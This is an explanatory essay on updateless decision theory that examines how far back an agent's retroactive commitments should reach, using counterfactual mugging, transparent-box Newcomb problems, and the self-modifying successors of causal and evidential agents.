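# How far back an updateless agent's commitments should reach

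## Updateless choice and the question of where it starts

Decision theory is the study of what an agent ought to do, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent starts with a prior, the set of probabilities it assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. It then observes something, revises those probabilities, and picks the act with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their revised probabilities). An agent that chooses this way is updateful.

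Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories on which an agent chooses among policies, which are rules that fix what it will do for every observation it might make. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior and does not re-evaluate the policies after each observation. Wei Dai proposed the first version in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that has since hosted much of the debate.

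An updateless agent does what it would have committed to doing, given some earlier state of knowledge, even if it never made any commitment. People who work on the theory disagree about which earlier state that should be.

### A coin that has already landed

Much of the discussion concerns a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and can work out what an agent would do in situations that never arise. It tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. It adds that on heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega is a predictor, meaning a being or process that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do.

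Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no future dealings to protect. The coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world worth caring about where it landed the other way. If the agent hands over the money, it is $100 poorer and nothing else changes.

Before the toss, however, paying has the higher expected value. A policy of paying loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half, so its expected value is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. A policy of refusing gains nothing however the coin lands, because Omega foresees the refusal and keeps its $10,000.

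| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying remains the better policy even if the numbers change a lot. Let money be the measure of utility, and let p be the probability of heads under the beliefs the agent uses to judge the policy. Paying is better whenever 10,000p exceeds 100(1 − p), which means p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Paying can also be better when Omega is a poor forecaster. If the coin is fair and Omega is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, paying is better as long as q exceeds 0.505. But an agent that updates on having seen tails sets p to zero, and refusing is then better.

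Readers of the post disagreed about whether the agent should pay. One commenter argued for paying by imagining that Omega instead tells the agent it would have had $10,000, but Omega found that it would have refused to pay. Anyone told this would wish to have been a payer, and the two pieces of news were equally likely. Another commenter replied that they are no longer equally likely, because the agent knows how the coin landed, and paying now cannot raise its chance of getting the $10,000.

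A symmetric version of the case makes refusing harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays out $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while one that refuses in both is certain to gain nothing. Yet an updateful agent that treats its two possible choices as independent will look at the coin, conclude that paying gains it nothing in the world it is in, and refuse.

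### The updateless rule

As a formula, the updateless rule is:

choose the policy π that maximises Σₒ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | π) is the probability, by the prior, that the outcome comes about if the agent follows π. The updateful rule is:

having observed x, choose the act a that maximises Σₒ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

An updateful agent maximises over acts, using probabilities conditioned on x. In counterfactual mugging, x is the news that the coin fell tails. Conditioning on x gives probability zero to every outcome in which the agent receives $10,000, while the updateless sum still includes those outcomes at their original weight.

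The updateless and updateful rules agree on most decisions. When what happens after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the updateless sum splits into separate pieces, one for each possible observation. The agent then maximises the whole by maximising each piece, which is what an updateful agent does anyway. The rules diverge when something in the world responds to what the agent would do in a different situation, or when a forecast of the agent's act affects whether the situation arises at all. An early explainer, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), pictures such things as telepathic robots, mechanical parts of the world that can detect a player's strategy before the player carries it out.

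Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses what it observes. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that began the family, gives an example. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must give a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy, judged before any ball has been drawn, is to answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. So the agent answers 1/2 at first and 4/9 after seeing one red ball, just as an updateful agent would. It uses its observations to find its place in the policy. *UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on turning UDT into a workable algorithm, says that "observations are for locating yourself."

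### From single acts to whole policies

Dai wrote his post while Eliezer Yudkowsky, another LessWrong author, was slow to publish his own theory, timeless decision theory. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and to a string X of memories and sensory data. The world is then a program, or a range of programs that might be the real one, and some of these programs run S. For each possible output Y, the algorithm works out how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility over all of them. Programs that neither call S with input X nor depend on its answer in some other way run the same whatever it returns. They don't affect the comparison, so the agent need not set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. Dai modelled counterfactual mugging as a short program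 of this kind, with heads and tails swapped. One branch takes $100 from the agent if S pays, and the other adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would have paid.

In this version, which later writers call UDT1 or UDT1.0, the agent judged everything by its prior but still chose one output at a time. Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best overall strategy. In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample and a fix, UDT1.1.

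LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a simple example of the fault. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. The best policy is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands. But an agent that decides only its present act has to guess what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. If it thinks the chance that it would have taken $20 is less than one in three, $10 is the better choice now. It can reason the same way on either side of the coin, and so end up with $10 when it could have had $20. This pattern is well known in game theory, where players who all want the same thing can still be in a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another available outcome, because no player can do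 better by changing its own move alone.

Under UDT1.1 the agent chooses the whole mapping from observations to acts at once, which is the rule in the formula above. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out both versions formally. In UDT1 the algorithm receives an input and computes the expected utility of each possible output. In UDT1.1 it computes the expected utility of each complete input–output mapping without using any input, then looks up the output when an input arrives. This repair affects the choice of starting point, because whatever the agent knows about the world while choosing has to come from the prior.

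### Commitments that nobody made

People can use contracts to hold themselves to a plan that will later look unattractive. Nesov notes that if the agent had heard of Omega's offer in advance, it could have signed a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it turns Omega down. Refusing would then cost more than paying. But in his case the agent learns of the offer and the result at the same moment, so it has no time to sign a contract.

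Updatelessness is meant to make precommitment unnecessary, a point Cole Wyeth credits to Abram Demski, another contributor to the theory, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. The agent acts as it would have committed itself to act at some starting point, even though it never made that commitment. This is retroactive precommitment, and the starting point is the state of knowledge from which the agent judges its policy.

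The agent gains dynamic consistency, which means that its later choices are those its earlier self would have wanted. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defines this as the condition that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if an agent could rationally settle on it in advance, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when the time came. An updateful agent in counterfactual mugging fails this condition because it can rationally choose the plan to pay before the toss but can't rationally carry it out afterward.

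The two leading updateful theories both fail here, though at different points. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it is evidence for, and causal decision theory rates it by what it brings about. According to the LessWrong entry, an evidential agent would accept a binding commitment to pay at any time before it learned how the coin fell. A causal agent would accept only before Omega had scanned it to simulate it. After the scan, nothing the agent does can affect the simulation, so it declines to commit even if it doesn't yet know the result of the toss. (Both agents may pay after all if they suspect that they are themselves the simulation.) An agent of either kind that binds itself whenever it sees an advantage in doing so will therefore benefit from some of these bargains and miss out on others, depending on how early it considers committing. Self-modification, in which an agent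 changes its own decision procedure to alter its later choices, has the same limit. The LessWrong entry also treats it as a hazard in artificial agents, since an inconsistent system has a motive to rewrite itself and may do it badly.

An agent can precommit retroactively and still refuse some requests for money. *UDT1.01* compares two further cases. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in a desert gets a lift only if the driver, a reliable predictor, foresees that the traveller will hand over $10,000 on reaching town. Travellers with a policy of paying lose $10,000 but survive, and the others die in the desert. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites that would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100. An owner with a policy of paying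 gets the letter when the house has no termites, and loses $199 on average. An owner with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when there are termites, and loses $100 on average. Refusing is better because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. In both cases the agent's policy helps determine whether it ever faces the choice.

### Which state of knowledge

The updateless rule needs a prior but doesn't supply one. In a textbook problem, the author supplies it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), which appeared a few months after Nesov's post, asked where the two figures of 0.5 in the sum come from, and traced them to Omega's statement that it had tossed a fair coin. An agent outside a textbook has no prior given to it and has held many different beliefs over time, so the rule's advice depends on which of those beliefs it uses. *UDT1.01* makes the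 related complaint that formal work on the theory puts a vast amount of information about the environment in the problem description from the outset, "with no explanation of where it comes from".

The starting point is a state of knowledge rather than a date, and it may or may not match what the agent believed at some moment in its life. In Nesov's case, the agent learned of the offer and the coin's result together, so it never knew about the offer without also knowing the result. The state of knowledge from which paying is worth $4,950 is therefore one the agent never occupied. We construct it by taking what the agent knows now and removing how the coin landed. Choosing an earlier date, such as the minute before the toss, would not guarantee ignorance of the result either. The coin is deterministic, so someone with enough physics and enough measurements could have known before the toss that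 it would land tails, and would have seen no value in a policy of paying.

A variation posted by a commenter called Caspian under *Counterfactual Mugging* shows how much depends on the choice. It adds No-mega, a second predictor as honest as Omega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to agents that would have paid. A box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. If Omega comes out, it plays the usual game with the coin. Suppose that p is 40 per cent and that the agent opens the box, meets Omega, and hears that the coin fell tails. The value of each policy is then as follows.

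| What the agent knows at the starting point | Pay Omega | Refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|
| The box is still closed | +$2,970 | +$4,000 |
| Omega has come out, the coin's result is unknown | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Omega has come out, the coin fell tails | −$100 | $0 |

An agent that judges from the closed box refuses, one that judges from the middle row pays, and one that uses everything it knows refuses. All three use the updateless formula and differ only in their prior. In the last row, the formula gives the same answer as the updateful rule.

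The commenters under the post did not settle which row is right. One held that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared, because by then the chance that Omega exists is close to 1. Another objected that this is updating, which an updateless agent is not supposed to do. A further reply was that using the old probabilities instead of the current ones seems obviously wrong. Each position amounts to a view about the starting point, although nobody in the thread used that term. A comment under Dai's first post proposed another starting point, suggesting that the agent should do what its creator would want, given what the creator expected when writing the code.

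Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists at a conference and reports that they do not agree on how far back an agent should retroactively precommit. An agent that starts early can profit from forecasts made before it learned anything, as a payer does in counterfactual mugging. But it also bases its decisions on early beliefs that may have been badly wrong, and since it does not re-evaluate its policies, experience may never correct the error.

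Four answers have support. The first, which Wyeth takes to be the strong and perhaps original view, is that the agent should start before it existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. A more moderate proposal is to start at the agent's first moment, or shortly after, when it can take its own existence and some basic facts about its world as given. A third option keeps the early start but lets the agent revise its prior when it conceives of possibilities the prior left out. The fourth is that the starting point itself might move forward as the agent learns, so that it judges its policies from a later and better informed state.

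## Starting before the agent existed

The earliest of these starting points is before anyone built the agent. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (March 2025), Wyeth describes the strong view that the agent should start "as early as possible", even if that means before its creation. His account of the disagreement draws on conversations at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University rather than a survey, and he calls himself a bit of an outsider to the theory's development.

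The argument for starting before the agent existed is that others may have read its code before deciding whether to create it. A programmer, customer, rival or machine can read a program and work out what it would do before it runs. The agent's policy can therefore affect the world before the agent acts. If the agent treats everything before its first moment as settled, it may miss gains that a different policy would have brought.

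*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains how a choice could matter to an earlier forecast by comparing two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. A predictor that has worked through an agent's code is in a similar position, because it has already computed, more or less accurately, what the agent will later compute. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It needs no signal travelling back in time, and it holds whichever computation happens first. In their theory, a close relative of UDT, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results.

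### Two transparent boxes

A version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how much such a forecast can be worth. A small transparent box holds $1,000, and a large transparent box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before anyone switched the agent on, a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time read the agent's code. It put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent now looks at the boxes and can take the large one or both.

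An updateful agent that sees that the large box is full compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares show that causal and evidential agents both do this, so the predictor usually leaves their large box empty. A policy specifies what the agent does if the large box is full and what it does if the box is empty, so there are four possible policies.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected value |
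|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, the predictor fills the large box 99 per cent of the time, and the agent collects the $1,000 when the box is empty, so the policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the large one full only when the predictor makes a mistake, so its policy is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full beats always taking both at any predictor accuracy above about 50.03 per cent.

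An agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when the large box is empty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the forecast depends only on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full.

An agent can reason this way even when it can see the money. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it treats its current reasoning as the procedure it runs when it sees a full box, which is the procedure the predictor examined. It then asks what would follow if that procedure returned "take both". Most likely, the large box would be empty and the agent would be running its procedure for an empty box instead.

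*On Functional Decision Theory* rejects this conclusion. It holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a million dollars. This is an objection to judging by policies at all, so it applies equally to agents that start late and agents that start early.

### A theory without a birth date

One argument for the earliest start comes from how Dai set up the theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the algorithm S has a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over how they run, but no record of when S first ran. A program on the list may run for a long time before it calls S, and the utility function covers the whole run, including the part before the call.

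Dai also counts programs that never call S but call something logically tied to it, such as a subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only the first bit of that output. A predictor that works through the agent's code before the agent is switched on runs something of this kind, so its forecast is among the consequences that S takes into account. McAllister's formal statement makes explicit that UDT1.1 settles its policy before any input arrives, so the agent's first perception has no special status.

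Dai went further and suggested that a general decision theory should, by default, cover all of Max Tegmark's proposed Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. An agent starting from there does not assume which universe it is in. Wyeth observes that an agent starting before its own creation would know nothing about the universe except perhaps what pure reason could establish. He sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse. He also expects that, in any one universe, agents that tried to do well across the whole multiverse would lose out to agents that cared only about that universe.

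The argument from the formalism is fairly weak. It shows that the theory doesn't need a birth date, but the same equations would work with a later start. A designer could list only programs that fit what the agent knows at switch-on, or a year afterwards, and S would run exactly as before. Dai's design leaves the choice of programs open, so we can't infer which choice is right from the fact that the design doesn't mention the agent's birth.

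### Yesterday's evidence

A better argument is that any later start looks arbitrary. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging ignores the news that the coin fell tails when it ranks its policies, because Omega's behaviour on heads depended on what the agent would do on tails. That reason is as strong a week after the agent hears the news as it is a minute after. And if the agent should set aside what it learned a minute after it was switched on, it is hard to see why the same information should count merely because the agent had it from the start.

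Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, came to a similar view by a different route. He was looking for a rule for agents that have no means of binding themselves, and described one that picks the acts an agent would have wanted to bind itself to. He called it cohesive decision theory. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which are policies covering every decision problem the agent could face, by the following sum:

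Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence, or degree of belief, in possibility wᵢ on the supposition that it follows strategy CS, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility it initially assigns to that possibility. The rule can be evidential or causal, depending on how one interprets the supposition.

The sum depends on which credences count as initial. Meacham considers using the first credences the agent ever had, but is uncomfortable with this because choosing these over, say, its last credences seems arbitrary. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. An agent that uses ur-priors sets aside everything it has learned, including whatever it knew at its first moment, so it starts from before it existed without having to pick a date.

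A commenter under Dai's post made the related point that an agent should apply the same theory to its past selves and its creator, because it produces its own later states much as a programmer produces an agent. Its decisions should not depend on which of them we label "creator". An agent that is loyal to its past self should then also be loyal to its maker, and to whoever made its maker. The commenter admitted not knowing how to turn this intuition into a claim that could be proven true or false.

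An obvious objection is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its present credences, not its initial ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by present credences, the objection assumes its conclusion. He thinks the rule is justified to the extent that it gives the right verdicts in particular cases. But this reply defends using an agent's first credences as well as it defends using ur-priors, so it gives no reason to prefer ur-priors.

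Objective Bayesians think that everyone has the same ur-prior, whereas subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ones. If the subjective Bayesians are right, an agent stripped of all its evidence still has beliefs that could reasonably have been otherwise. Going back to an ur-prior then replaces an arbitrary date with an arbitrary prior. The argument from arbitrariness is therefore strongest for people who believe there is one correct set of beliefs to hold without evidence.

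### The designer's point of view

The remaining argument is that a decision theory is partly a specification for a good agent. Dai asks which output the algorithm S should give, and sets aside the answer "run S" because the question is what S should be. LessWrong's entry similarly describes the optimal agent as the one with the best algorithm. Someone choosing between programs before running them compares how each would do across the situations it might face, including how others would respond to its code. A designer who expected the predictor in the box example to inspect the program would write one that leaves the $1,000 when the large box is full. The designer would consider it a fault if the program took the $1,000 after seeing the money.

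The proposal mentioned earlier, that an agent should do what its creator would want, is an attempt to make this precise. The comment's author imagined a creator with enough time and computing power to write a lookup table with the best output for every input the agent might receive. The agent tries to return whatever that table would contain. The author wanted an algorithm that needed no exceptions for awkward cases, and argued that the agent would pay in counterfactual mugging because paying maximised the creator's expected utility at the time of coding.

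A commenter in the discussion underneath pointed out a limit to this. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the creator wrote any code. A creator who follows causal decision theory will reason that the prediction is already fixed and that an instruction to pay can only lose money, so they will enter "give $0" in the table. Although the creator's point of view predates the agent, how the agent treats still earlier events depends on how the creator makes decisions. Another commenter objected that human creators decide with brains rather than decision theories, so the way they happen to decide can't tell us what makes a good design.

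Another gap in the argument is that designers have evidence about the world. Wyeth suggests that people debating these theories are already doing a designer's job, since they use everything they know about agency in our universe to work out which policy would make the best agent. Similarly, an engineer designs a bridge before it exists, but uses what is known about gravity. The design argument therefore gives a good reason to judge an agent from outside its own life, but no reason to judge it from a prior formed without any evidence.

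### What an agent can learn from there

Like the agent with the urn of coloured balls, an agent whose commitments date from before its birth can still learn. Yudkowsky says that learning, from an updateless standpoint, is reacting to new information as one's past self would want in that branch of the possibilities. He adds that such an agent should never have to stay ignorant to remain consistent, except when another agent sets out to punish it for having learned something and would accept a loss to do so.

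In Meacham's formal version, each decision problem that a strategy covers includes the agent's credences at that moment. What the agent has learned therefore affects which act the strategy picks, but not which strategy ranks highest. In the box example, the agent looks, believes what it sees, and acts differently depending on whether the large box is full, but it doesn't use that observation to reconsider its policy.

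If an agent's commitments reach back to before it existed, however, the past self in Yudkowsky's account is hypothetical, so someone has to work out what a self with that prior would have wanted. The account also leaves open whether those wishes would have been sensible, and Wyeth mainly worries that starting this early would make any fault in the prior much worse.

### What the earlier start adds

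In the box example, starting at switch-on gives the same advice as starting before the agent existed, even though the forecast was made before then. At switch-on the predictor has already read the code and either filled the large box or left it empty, but the agent has not looked, so it can still estimate how likely the box is to be full given each policy it might have. If it counts non-causal correlations, the probability is 99 per cent for a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full, and 1 per cent for a policy of always taking both. The two policies are again worth $990,010 and $11,000.

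Meacham makes the same point about evidential agents. One that can bind herself before she sees into the transparent boxes will bind herself to taking only the large one. What matters to her is whether she has seen the contents, and it makes no difference that the predictor has already acted. (A causal agent would have had to bind itself before the predictor read its code.)

Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion about what LessWrong writers call Son of EDT, the policy an evidential agent would adopt if it could commit itself using everything it currently knows. He doesn't see why such an agent should act much less reasonably than an updateless one, except perhaps "around boundary conditions" at its creation.

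Suppose we change the example so that the agent's builders store an accurate record of the large box's contents in its memory before they switch it on. An agent that ranks its policies from its first moment then already knows what the box holds. If the record shows that the box is full, this agent expects $1,000,000 from leaving the $1,000 and $1,001,000 from taking both, so it takes both. An agent that ranks its policies from before it was built sets the record aside when ranking them, and leaves the $1,000 even when the record shows that the box is full. The predictor can tell the two agents apart by reading their code, so the first gets $11,000 on average and the second gets $990,010.

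For an agent that counts non-causal correlations, starting its commitments before its creation matters only if it already knows something relevant when it is created. Its builders can keep the contents of a box out of its memory, but it can always tell that it exists. If its commitments start at its creation, it therefore gives no weight to the possibility that someone read its code and decided not to build it. With an earlier start, it does consider that possibility, and may have reason to act in a way that would have led someone to build it.

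## Starting at the agent's first moment

An agent could instead start its commitments at the first moment when it could have bound itself, and take as given whatever it knew then. This requires neither a prior stripped of all evidence nor a guess about what a creator would have wanted. The argument for starting there begins with a calculation that even an updateful agent would make.

### What an agent gains by binding itself

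The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well. Arbital's draft *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an example using the standard Newcomb's problem, in which the large box is opaque. A causal agent that expects Omega to visit might pay an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once Omega has made its prediction, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left the large box empty. It then collects $1,000, having spent $200 on the assistant.

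Suppose an updateful agent can rewrite its own decision procedure and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Omega will one day play the counterfactual mugging game with it. Omega has not yet tossed the coin or examined the agent. Both Omega and the agent can predict that the agent will refuse to pay after tails, so the agent expects to gain nothing from the visit. If it were an agent that pays, the visit would be worth $4,950. Rewriting itself to pay is therefore worth 0.01 × $4,950 = $49.50 today, and the agent should do so if the rewrite costs less than that.

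The agent reaches this conclusion using only its current beliefs and the ordinary consequences of an act, since Omega will examine the changed code. Even people who think it rational to take both boxes can accept this. Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, calls it "uncontroversial" that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so.

The agent doesn't have to foresee the particular games it will play. A general change will serve it better than a list of special cases: from now on, whatever happens, do what I would now choose for that situation. As a formula, the agent's choice of successor is:

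choose the policy π that maximises Σₒ P₀(o | I adopt π) × U(o)

Here P₀ stands for the agent's probabilities at the moment of the change. This is the updateless rule with P₀ as its prior, so an updateful agent that can rewrite itself has reason to become updateless from that moment on. (A causal agent reads P₀(o | I adopt π) as the probability that adopting π would bring o about, which makes a large difference, as we will see.)

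In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats a decision theory's recommending a switch to a different theory as a kind of inconsistency, and notes that causal decision theory does this in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory has a similar problem when the boxes are transparent. Meacham shows that an evidential agent would judge always taking only the large box to be a better rule than evidential decision theory.

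The same formula shows why an agent that changes itself has no reason to honour commitments it would have wanted to make earlier, since P₀ already includes everything it has learned by the time of the change. If Omega has already announced tails, the agent will leave itself free to refuse this time but bind itself to pay in any game whose coin has yet to land. From then on, it makes the choices it wanted when it changed itself. It may know that it would have wanted different choices the day before, but it no longer holds the beliefs behind that preference.

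### Commitments the agent had no time to make

Wyeth asks why an agent whose commitments reach back to its creation wouldn't make them then, rather than retroactively. Wyeth answers that the agent has limited computing power, so it can't think through every possible commitment when it is created. It makes them retroactively once it has had time to see their value.

This answer takes the proposal beyond what the self-modification argument establishes. Suppose an agent adopts the general rule at birth and later meets a game it had never imagined. It has already made a commitment and only needs to work out what that commitment implies. Another agent made no commitment at birth and first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails. It would have gained from changing itself earlier, but doing so now is too late to secure that gain. To conclude that it should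 pay, we need the further premise that an agent should act as if it had made the commitments it would have been wise to make.

Schwarz's view of commitment gives a reason to doubt this premise. He takes committing oneself to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decision. Doing so can be worthwhile, but that doesn't settle what a later self should do if it is still free to decide. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* he adds that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of someone else. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When both defect, neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone, so Schwarz does not count the worse outcome against either of their choices.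 He thinks the same is true of a person's choices at different times.

People who favour a retroactive start can reply that it's odd for a rational agent to need tools to restrain itself. Arbital makes this complaint about causal decision theory, which leaves two subjects to study: how to decide rationally, and which irrational algorithm a rational agent would force on its future self. An agent that already acts as it would have bound itself to act needs only one theory, and doesn't have to pay armed assistants to enforce its commitments. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't explain why the free agent in front of Omega should care about a chance that it missed.

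### What a causal agent turns itself into

How an agent modifies itself depends on the decision theory it uses to choose the modification. Writers on LessWrong and Arbital use the name "Son of CDT" for what a causal agent becomes when it modifies itself. In Arbital's example, an agent starts with causal decision theory and gains the ability to rewrite its code at 7am. Omega will predict its choice in Newcomb's problem at 9am, using a scan of the agent taken at either 6am or 8am.

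If Omega scans the agent at 8am, the change at 7am comes first and affects what Omega finds. A successor that takes only the large box will probably find $1,000,000 in it, so the agent builds one. If Omega scanned the agent at 6am, the change comes too late to alter the scan. When the causal agent compares successors, it therefore holds fixed the probability p that Omega will fill the large box on the basis of that scan. A successor that takes only the large box gets p × $1,000,000 on average, and one that takes both gets $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent builds a successor that takes one box when the prediction uses information from after 7am, and both when it uses earlier information.

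Omega may predict equally well in both cases, because it can work out from the 6am scan how the agent will change itself at 7am. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, Son of CDT averages $990,000 when Omega scanned it after the change and $11,000 when Omega scanned its predecessor. Arbital treats a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself in the same way. The successor cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7am and defects against one made before, even if that clone changed itself in the same way at 7am.

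Passing the problem to another successor doesn't help. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment when the causal agent first wrote the new code has "magical significance" for all of its descendants, because each one checks whether a predictor's knowledge of it is causally downstream of that moment.

The cut-off can harm the agent when other people know about it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and will deactivate it for $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent will pay, because it prefers losing $100 million to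 losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the agent were one that would refuse to pay.

A causal agent that could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained its code would become one that refuses. But Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version they call Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher already has the agent's original code. The causal agent knows that the researcher leaves alone agents who refuse, but it believes that changing itself can't affect the researcher's forecast, so it never makes the change that would protect it.

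Starting at the first moment therefore leaves a causal agent exposed to anyone who studied its design before it was switched on. Meacham makes this point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. Even if the agent can bind itself from birth, it can't influence the prediction, so it takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. A committed causal theorist will not see this as a failure, since nothing the agent could have done would have filled the large box.

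### What an evidential agent turns itself into

Wyeth recommends the evidential counterpart, Son of EDT. He describes it as roughly equivalent to sequential policy evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates whole policies by what adopting them would be evidence for. At 7am, an evidential agent treats its choice of successor as evidence about what Omega predicted from the 6am scan. If it builds a successor that takes one box, Omega probably foresaw this and will fill the large box. The agent therefore binds itself to take one box whether Omega scanned it before or after the change.

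What an evidential agent knows when it makes a commitment limits what it will commit to. Suppose the large box in the game with transparent boxes turns out to be full. The table shows whether three kinds of agent take the $1,000 beside it. The last column assumes the agent counts non-causal correlations.

| When the predictor read the code | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | Agent that starts before it existed |
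|---|---|---|---|
| After the change | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Before the change, with the agent not yet knowing what the box holds | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Before the change, with the agent already knowing that the box is full | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |

Meacham considers whether the case in the bottom row counts against an evidential agent that can bind itself. He imagines that the agent has known from its first moment that the large box is empty. It will take the $1,000 and end up poor, and one might ask why it isn't rich if its theory is so good. He replies that this is an objection only when an agent can expect in advance to do better by following some other rule. This agent never expected that, because on its first credences, taking only the large box would get it nothing.

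One could try to restate the complaint using objective chances, by supposing that the predictor's method has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. By those chances, agents that always take one box do better on average. Meacham answers that if the agent doesn't know the chances, it does worse only because of its ignorance. If it does know them, he says, its first credences are faulty, since they don't match what it believes the chances are. His answer is persuasive if we are judging how well the agent reasoned, but a designer choosing between agents would still prefer the one that takes one box.

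Wyeth expects Son of EDT to do well in Newcomb-like problems that it anticipated facing, and he thinks that condition is reasonable. But he warns that an agent that can modify itself without restriction might start doing so at the moment of its creation, when it knows essentially nothing. It would then fix its policies using beliefs hardly better than those of an agent that starts before it exists. He thinks it might do a little better with mathematical facts, because it can use those it has worked out by the time of each change, and it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to change.

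He blames the situation more than the theory. He says that, whatever decision theory an agent uses, it is unsafe to hand "a newborn agent a screwdriver" unless one can undo the damage and restart it. If the agent waits until it has matured, it might make only sensible changes. If someone could construct a suitably cautious prior, that might also make early commitments look unattractive. But an agent that waits may learn in the meantime that a coin has landed badly, and it will then decline to commit to paying.

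Wyeth also admits that Son of EDT is not a clean theory. An agent using evidential decision theory does not reliably endorse successors that also use it, so it may modify itself repeatedly, in increasingly arcane ways, and end up with a policy that is hard to understand. He suspects that we could still analyse how the agent behaves on the problems we care about.

### Insurance that arrives too late

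In *Acausal trade* (2017), Stuart Armstrong makes the strongest argument against going further back. He argues against the idea that an agent should ignore the fact that it exists and keep to a bargain among all possible agents, including those with quite different values. He thinks the case for such a bargain looks like the case for updateless theories but is quite different, because an agent that exists gains nothing from the bargain.

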